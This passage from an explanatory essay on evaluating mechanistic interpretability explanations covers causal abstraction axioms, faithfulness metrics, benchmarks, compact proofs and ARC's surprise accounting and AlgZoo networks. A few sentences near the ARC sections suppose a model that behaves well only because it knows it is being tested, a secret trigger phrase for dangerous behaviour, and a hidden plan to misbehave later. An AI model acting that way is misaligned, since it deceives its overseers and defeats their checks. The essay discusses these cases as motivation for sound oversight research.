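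| Axiom | What must match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's result after its first i steps, and the symbols that α reads from the network at that point |
| Component equivalence | The same two things, if step i starts from symbols read from the real network |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's output before and after the program's first i steps replace the network's first i components |
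| Component replaceability | The network's output before and after step i alone replaces component i |

Each match must hold on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs. For component equivalence, write h for the network's state before component i, tᵢ for that component and eᵢ for the program's step. The axiom is then

Pr[αᵢ(tᵢ(h)) = eᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(h))] ≥ 1 − ε

The prefix axioms are included because errors can accumulate. If a program has ten steps and each is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, every step passes with ε = 0.01, but the whole program may be wrong on 10%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known explanation of a network that does modular (clock-face) addition came with evidence for the component axioms but not for the prefix axioms. A judge can check all four axioms with little computation by counting matches on a set of test inputs.

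Their example is a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, a standard logic problem. Each input is a formula such as (x or y) and (y or not z), and the network has to determine whether any choice of true or false for the variables makes the whole formula true. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables. The researchers trained the network on a balanced set of more than a million formulas, and it was right on 99.76% of the test formulas.

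The researchers found that the first layer parses the formula. At the second item in each clause, it attends mostly to that item and the one before, and stores the clause at that position. The second layer attends mainly to those positions and evaluates the formula by working through the possible assignments, which number only 32 for five variables. Attention patterns were not enough to interpret the second layer, so the researchers used a program that learns decision trees to describe what the layer's units compute. They present evidence that the resulting explanation satisfies the axioms.

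This standard is much more complete than a circuit for one behaviour, but the network had only one task. The axioms also don't require the program to be readable, so a copy of the network would satisfy them. Palumbo and colleagues leave readability to human judgement because it depends on the field and the reader.

### The score depends on how parts are removed

The 87% score for GPT-2's name circuit depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores above 100% and below 0%. At 100%, the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the full model does, and below 0% it favours the wrong one. Cutting the connections between parts gave substantially higher scores than removing whole attention heads. Replacing activations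 with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's score difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher figures for the real circuit. Scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

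Miller and colleagues argue that the method used to remove part of a network is part of the question being tested. Their example is a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. Its designers compiled it from a short program, so they know exactly how it works. One connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activation with the one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so by this test the circuit doesn't need the connection. But setting the activation to zero breaks the model, so the connection is necessary by that test. Both results are correct, but they apply to different tasks, and only the task in the second test includes working out the positions.

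GPT-2's name circuit is similar. Replacing heads' outputs with their averages preserves the information that a name comes next, while setting them to zero means the circuit has to work that out too. This difference in task answers most of the objection, as long as a sponsor specifies the method before anyone enters. It doesn't account for the variation between sentences, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

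### Incompatible explanations can pass the same test

Even when the method is fixed, more than one explanation can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms, both of which fitted the network, and found 159 ways to match them to it with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

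Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. The researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

These networks are very different from language models, and most had much more capacity than their task required. The count of 85 circuits is also based only on faithfulness. A completeness test would probably reject many of them, because they leave out parts that the network also uses. That wouldn't rule out the 159 matches, which passed a stricter test.

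Méloux and colleagues discuss three replies. The first is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions from different basic quantities. The second is to adopt the full theory of causal abstraction, which has to account for every state of the network, including those that the usual accuracy score ignores. The third is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave only one candidate.

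*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) suggests reducing the count by grouping all the matches that lead to the same interpretation into one class. This helps if the rival explanations differ only in where they locate an algorithm, but not if they name different algorithms. The pragmatic reply is the easiest for a sponsor to accept, but two entrants could then both win with explanations that contradict each other.

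### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

A further weakness of causal abstraction is that almost any network matches any algorithm for the same task if the map from activations to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. One of the main conditions is that different inputs produce different activations. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from the activations at any layer and compute whatever values the algorithm needs, using the network only as a source of the input.

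A flexible enough map between an algorithm and a network's activations can make the two match even when the network can't do the task. On the task of picking the right name to complete a sentence, such a map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also matched the algorithm to the smallest models in the Pythia series, which can't do the task either. Philosophers met the same difficulty decades ago, when they found that almost any physical system counts as running almost any program if the rules are loose enough.

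The usual reply is to restrict the map so that the proof no longer applies, most often to linear functions, which can only read information stored as directions in the activations. But there is strong evidence that networks store some information in other ways, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Surprise accounting, which measures an explanation's assumptions in bits, is one attempt to put both on the same scale.

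In their experiments, both trained and untrained networks could reach a perfect match, but simpler maps were enough as training progressed. This suggests a practical check, in which a judge applies the entrant's method to a copy of the model with random weights and discounts any score that the copy also reaches. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that researchers should tie the choice of maps to how well an explanation generalises and predicts.

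### A public benchmark for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, fixes many of these choices in advance. It covers four tasks: picking the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. All entrants use the same replacement inputs, and the final scores come from a private test set, which for the name task contains names that entrants haven't seen.

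One track scores methods for finding circuits. Its measure of faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the score difference between the right answer and the answer to the replacement input, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything removed. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the network does. Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards, and the benchmark plots f against size.

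It then computes two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is perfect. CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it "better" than the model. CMD suits an explanation better, because a circuit that exaggerates the model's preference is also inaccurate.

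*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest on this benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives the best CMD for some of the tasks.

| Task and model | Random circuit | Best earlier method | Best contest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Right name, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
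| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Easy science, Gemma 2 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hard science, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | No entry |

The earlier methods mostly estimate the effect of each connection from gradients, which is much faster than patching connections one by one. One successful team averaged the results of several such methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. CMD improved only slightly, partly because the earlier scores were already close to zero, but CPR improved more. The averaging team reached a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2, compared with 2.30 for the best earlier method. Both figures are above 1, which means that the circuits overshoot the model. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the score.

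The benchmark is a good way to compare search methods, but a low CMD doesn't mean that anyone has a small, accurate explanation. The score gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the connections, the only ones a person might hope to read, account for about a hundredth of the area. A method whose circuits were useless below that size and perfect above it would still score about 0.01, which is nearly perfect.

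The benchmark includes one network that its designers trained to use a known circuit, so they could check the answers directly. On that network, the best earlier method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time.

The other track tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the carried digit in a sum. Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better for this than plain neurons. In Llama 3.1, averaged over layers, 38% of carried-digit swaps made with autoencoder features gave the answer that the school method of addition predicts, compared with 47% of swaps made with neurons. A method that trains directions specifically for the variable reached 54% on average and only 65% in its best layer.

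One team entered this track in the contest, with two methods that add a non-linear step during training. On questions about which country a city is in, the methods raised the figure for Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. Given Sutter's result, Arad and colleagues want further checks that such methods find variables the model uses, because a flexible enough method could have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

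## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts performance

A judge can test whether an explanation lets someone work out from a network's weights how often the network is right. Running the network on a sample of inputs measures its accuracy but doesn't explain it. An entrant who understood the network should be able to deduce the figure. This test gives the judge a number to check and, unlike tests that intervene on the network, doesn't require choosing how to remove parts of it.

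### Proving that a network finds the largest number

The strictest kind of deduction is a mathematical proof. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. Each receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The transformers have one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy over all possible inputs is 99.92%.

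The head gives more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies whatever it attends to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the list 10, 20, 40, 41, the head therefore gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40.

Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. A program computes a figure from the weights, and a general argument shows that this figure can never be higher than the network's true accuracy. The researchers measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They devised 102 strategies, including these:

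| Proof | What it uses from the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network splits into separate paths, and order barely matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention also depends almost entirely on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cruder sums | The same, but not the fact that some terms barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

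The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. The cubic proof needs far fewer, because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. If the network is right on lists made from only the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on lists that mix those other numbers. To certify 5, 9, 30, 12, for example, the program only has to check lists made from 5, 30 and 12, or from 9, 30 and 12, that contain 30 and end in 12. The sub-cubic proof groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes that the network copies whichever would do the most harm.

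Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees and needed more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues estimated that the brute-force proof leaves about a billion free parameters unexplained, compared with about 8,000 for the sub-cubic proof. When they compared networks using proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention followed the simple size rule more closely, although the relationship was fairly loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general way to grade explanations, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

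### Why small errors spoil a proof

A proof has to assume that any unexplained parts of the model have the worst possible values for performance, rather than typical ones. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

The worst-case error can be far larger than the typical error. Suppose a layer adds up 10,000 small errors, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. They mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 1. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it shows that the errors can't all have the same sign. If the next layer adds up 10,000 such totals, the typical result is about 100 and the worst case is a million.

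Something similar happened in the proofs. The table of weights that sets the attention is the product of four smaller tables, and a single simple pattern accounts for nearly all of it. Replacing the product with that pattern introduces only a small error. To save operations, the researchers tried simplifying each of the four tables separately and allowing for the worst way their errors could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In another strategy, the guaranteed accuracy was 63% with one way of bounding the remainder and 0.0003% with another.

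Proving that the errors cancel would solve this, but there may be no short reason why they do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that funded the work, concluded that proofs are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty to proving that the digits of π are evenly spread. Mathematicians believed that they were, but could not rule out a hidden pattern.

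### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC instead proposes assuming that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and making a best guess on that basis. By the same reasoning, we would guess that one in ten digits of π is a zero, and revise the guess if someone found a pattern. Interpretability researchers already reason this way when they say that a neuron detects curves because it receives input from another curve detector. They have not proved that no third neuron cancels the signal, but they assume this until someone finds one that does.

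Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the idea to the network that finds the largest number. The analysis roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, unlike the accuracy guaranteed by a valid proof, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

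ARC now calls such a result a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a rough calculation from the weights suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. A statistician would estimate an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator can count only the 100 inputs it has checked, so if there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, its estimate must be 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero. It can give an estimate of 1 only if it also has an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

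That makes sense for a group that worries about deception, though it seems perverse as statistics. If a model behaves well on every test because it can tell it is being tested, a sample of its behaviour gives false reassurance, but a reason found in its weights might not.

### Competing with random sampling

One of ARC's two ways to score an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. Sampling is a strong baseline, with an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single result divided by the number of random inputs. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, regardless of the network's size.

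ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M be a type of network and θ its weights. The conjecture is that there is an estimator G for each type such that, for every θ, some explanation π makes G at least as accurate as sampling. The explanation may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. For any tolerance ε, G has to finish in about the time of 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error has to satisfy

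E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

Here E is an average, Var is the variance, x is a random input, and c is a random context that sets which question about the network G has to answer. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples.

ARC added the random context c so that the same explanation would have to work for many questions. In the first version, there was only one average to estimate for the network, so the "explanation" could simply be the answer. The judge of a prize could likewise draw the quantities to be estimated at random after entries close.

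ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better when a network has a lot of structure. It gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one such failure.

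In the discussion of *ARC progress update*, a reader objected that plain random sampling is not the strongest method to compare with a mechanistic estimate, since statisticians have methods that concentrate on the inputs that matter most. ARC replied that these methods do better by exploiting structure, which a mechanistic estimate can also exploit.

The principle is still a conjecture. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes how ARC made it work for some networks with random weights, and ARC built its 2026 contest on that problem. Trained networks are harder because training can put almost any kind of structure into the weights.

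### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, is meant to show when an explanation is complete. It uses the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise uses the same formula as a language model's loss, so an event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. An explanation's total surprise increases each time it relies on something that could have turned out otherwise, such as a weight being positive. The total also increases if the network's performance would still be unlikely given everything in the explanation.

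ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
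| Each AND in one half has an OR in the same place in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR saves many bits. The last row completes the explanation with the fact that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half. The final gate therefore computes "this or its opposite", which is always true.

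Finding the pattern of NOT gates took 15 extra bits and lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, yet the full explanation depends on it. A prize that paid for each reduction in surprise would have awarded almost nothing for this step.

By ARC's definition, someone fully understands a model when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the model. Roughly speaking, if one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would perform as well as the trained model, training has supplied 40 bits. If an explanation's total surprise is 60 bits, about 20 of those bits are coincidence that a better explanation might remove. The definition also allows for memorised facts, because a lookup table counts as a good explanation if nothing shorter exists.

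Unlike the intervention tests, this gives a judge a reason to stop asking for more detail. But the judge would need to know how many bits of optimisation went into the model, and for a trained network that has to be estimated. The number of bits in the weights sets an upper limit, but it may be far above the true figure.

### A ten-parameter network, worked in full

In January 2026 ARC released a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases for full explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of them, all trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step:

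h(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h(t) + W_hi x(t))

logits = W_oh h(n)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector h holds the hidden units' activations and starts at zero. The number read at step t is x(t), and n is the length of the list. The network outputs the position with the highest logit.

The smallest of the three models has two hidden units and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to identify the smaller one. It has 2 input weights, 4 hidden weights and 4 output weights.

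Multiplying everything that enters a unit by a positive number and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number gives an equivalent network. ARC used this freedom to set the input weights to +1 and −1. The hidden weights then have the form

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | −a | b |
| To unit 2 | c | −d |

where a and d are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. After both numbers, the activations of the two units are

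A = ReLU(x₁ − a·ReLU(x₀) + b·ReLU(−x₀))

B = ReLU(−x₁ + c·ReLU(x₀) − d·ReLU(−x₀))

Because of the signs of the output weights, the logit for x₁ minus the logit for x₀ is

Δ = vB − uA

where u and v are positive. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₁ is the smaller number and negative when x₀ is.

Each unit is either active or at zero, which divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, Δ is a linear function of the inputs.

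| Inputs | Active units | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0, x₁ below ax₀ | B | v(cx₀ − x₁) | Always right |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ between ax₀ and cx₀ | Both | (ua + vc)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ | Nearly always right |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ above cx₀ | A | u(ax₀ − x₁) | Always right |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ above dx₀ | A | u(bx₀ − x₁) | Always right |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ between bx₀ and dx₀ | Both | (ub + vd)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ | Nearly always right |
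| x₀ < 0, x₁ below bx₀ | B | v(dx₀ − x₁) | Always right |

In the first row, x₁ is less than ax₀, and a is at most 1, so x₁ is the smaller number. Since c is at least 1, cx₀ is greater than x₁ and Δ is positive, as it should be. The other wedges with one active unit work in much the same way.

Mistakes can happen only in the two wedges where both units are active, which contain the line x₀ = x₁. The network would make no mistakes there if the two coefficients, such as ua + vc and u + v, were equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

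The error rate follows from this. The network changes its answer along a line whose slope is off by about 1/2,048, which at 45 degrees is an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. This happens in two wedges, so the total angle in which the network is wrong is 1/2,048. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes every direction equally likely. The error rate is therefore

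(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the rate that ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations. A random sample of 13,000 inputs would contain about one mistake on average, so sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all 10 weights and whether each of the 4 hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1.
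- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 wedges with one active unit.
- 22 bits for finding that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other 2 wedges, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits, and almost nothing is left unexplained. The second item looks like double counting, because the table shows that those comparisons follow from the sizes of the hidden weights. Without that item, the total would be 36 bits. ARC says 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding, although it did not measure the optimisation separately.

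The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand, with every weight set to +1 or −1. Given 3 and then 1, this version ends with A = 0 and B = 2. Its logits are −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so it correctly picks the 1.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking wedges one by one works only for very small networks. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the surprise of the explanation soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights. For example, 432 weights stored at 32 bits each take up 13,824 bits, so a list of 14,000 regions would exceed that even at one bit per region.

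The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries that let it treat many regions together, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that use different amounts of computation. Both roughly matched the accuracy measured by sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one. It also used what it had learned to build a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

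The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden units and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could read five of the units. Units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if all have been negative). At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of both units' previous values, and unit 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. On the list 1, 3, 2 they behave like this:

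| After reading | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Unit 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. Unit 6 does the same but ignores the second most recent number, and unit 1 ignores the third most recent. These features are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that uses 22 hidden units to compute all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums, and it is right 99% of the time.

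ARC does not count this as an explanation of the trained network. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that are much harder to read, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to those in the version it built. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated units. Above all, none of this gives a good estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy. A researcher who saw the five units might well guess that the network is nearly perfect, and the descriptions don't account for the 4.7% of lists it gets wrong.

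ARC therefore posed an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks. ARC says it would consider success on most of its larger networks, including this one, a major research breakthrough.

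Two readers posted partial answers in the comments. One found that the activations of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 are approximately a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the activations. But the reader did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which it must output.

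To explain this, Keane, the other reader, proposed that the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step and that the output weights turn its angle into a position. A smaller adjustment distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after. Keane also reported that removing almost any unit hurts accuracy badly, so the network appears to use all 16.

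ARC asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights rather than observing them in runs. Keane then worked out which units are active at each moment, which reduces the network to a linear formula. However, the formula differs for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers, and a list of ten has 90 such pairs.

Keane made the mechanism easier to see by setting every number except the two largest to zero. The network is then right 100% of the time, so all of its mistakes must involve the other eight numbers. The analysis may explain well why the network usually succeeds, but it cannot predict the network's 95.3% accuracy without also accounting for those eight.

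Nobody appears to have published a solution by early December 2026, with or without AI help. An ARC researcher wrote earlier in the year that the group did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

### Does a good estimate amount to understanding?

An explanation can produce a correct estimate without helping anyone understand the network. ARC expects that the explanation of a large model could be as long as its weights and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read it and compute the estimate. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this. A sponsor who wants to know how often a model will fail might accept such an explanation, but one who wants engineers to learn how the model works would need a separate test of readability.

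Average performance is also a poor guide to single cases. A reader can't tell from an estimate of 95.3% which lists the network will get wrong. An explanation could predict a language model's average performance very well without mentioning a secret phrase that triggers rare but dangerous behaviour.

ARC's answer is to estimate a different quantity, such as the probability of a catastrophic output, on inputs chosen to make that output more likely. There is some evidence that this can work on a small scale. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods that use the internals of small transformers estimate the chance of rare outputs better than naive sampling does.

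David Matolcsi, who has also worked with ARC, raises a deeper problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC's method searches for whatever explains a model's good performance. A plan to misbehave later contributes nothing to performance now, so the explanation may leave it out. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the group now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones. ARC also hopes to check whether a model did well on a particular input for its usual reasons, but has not yet managed to define that mathematically.

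It is also unclear how much explaining networks with a few hundred parameters would help explain models with billions. ARC argues that large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully should first be able to explain networks that do only those tasks. This argument is persuasive if "fully" means accounting for every bit of surprise, but weaker for a prize that covers only a model's main behaviours. A tiny network must fit its whole task into a few units, while a larger one might have room to do the same computation more legibly. On the other hand, a language model's performance also depends on real text, which has no simple formula like the normal distribution. ARC would estimate the text's properties from samples and use strict deduction only for the model.

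Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, believes that large models differ from other computations only in degree and that explanations of them exist. But in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he thinks it more likely than not that finding an explanation is much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

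ARC wants to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms, whereas entrants to its AlgZoo challenge start from finished weights. One reason is that a finished network could in principle have structure that no practical analysis can find. A sponsor who gave entrants only the final weights of a large model would be setting a harder problem than the one ARC hopes to solve. The sponsor could make it easier by also releasing the training data and copies of the model saved throughout training.

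## How much of a large model current tools explain

Nobody has yet deduced the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network from its weights. But in October 2026 Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron "poles" in a 32-billion-parameter model have one main job. These are compatible because someone can know what a part responds to without being able to work out what the whole network will do. The figures for other tools each measure a share of something different.

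### How a machine scores a neuron's label

A neuron label is a short description of what activates a neuron, such as "mentions of the Titanic". People can write labels by reading the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, but a large model has far too many neurons for that. In 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata automated the work for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons:

1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation at each token, and wrote a description.
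2. GPT-4 then read other passages with only the description to go on, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The team scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the description was no help.

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Token | the | Titanic | , | a | steamship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
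| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "mentions of the Titanic" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's team found that 1.7% of the neurons (about 5,200) had labels that scored above 0.7 on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. The score is a correlation, so its square gives the share of the variation that a label accounts for, which is about half for a score of 0.7. A label can score about 0.75 even if it misses one of the two words that activate a neuron.

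The figure depends on the quality of the labelling system as well as on the neurons, and labelling systems have improved. In 2024 researchers used AI models to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a subset that people had also labelled, the AI descriptions scored slightly higher than the human ones on an automatic measure (0.61 against 0.55).

A label can be accurate about when a neuron activates and still miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the same Llama model that adds the token "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, and someone who looked only at the inputs would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

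### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the neurons that first persuaded them that networks are tangled. The most famous is the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55 in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata now reads this neuron as a detector of V shapes.

The V shape also fits images other than those already discussed. This strengthens the argument, because a person can usually find something that two objects share. The neuron responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables but, as Hindustan Times reported, not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make the more modest claim that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share.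 A later part of the network that receives a strong signal from this neuron still needs input from other neurons to determine whether the picture shows a cat.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what the essay calls recursive generalisation: as training goes on, a neuron also starts responding to things related to what it first detected. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call this combination arbitrary, as it would be under superposition, but the neuron's training history explains it.

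The essay also reports an experiment on InceptionV1, a model in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers to learn, kept the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, a neuron responded to many kinds of car instead of one, but not to unrelated objects. This is good evidence that the original layer was hard to interpret because of its design rather than a shortage of neurons. It is less clear how much the result shows about language models.

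*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an older image classifier. It compared explanations based on neurons with explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations were less complete and harder for people to understand, though other image models may differ.

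*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that whether a network uses superposition is partly separate from whether its neurons are readable. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, and stores one feature as (0.7, 0.7) and the other as (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But this isn't superposition, because the network has no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere with each other. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition, and explaining some of them another way doesn't prove that superposition never happens.

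### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata's audit covered Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and counted poles rather than neurons. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, either positive or negative. In GPT-2 the negative end hardly exists, because the network turns most negative values into something close to zero. Neurons in most current language models multiply two numbers instead:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

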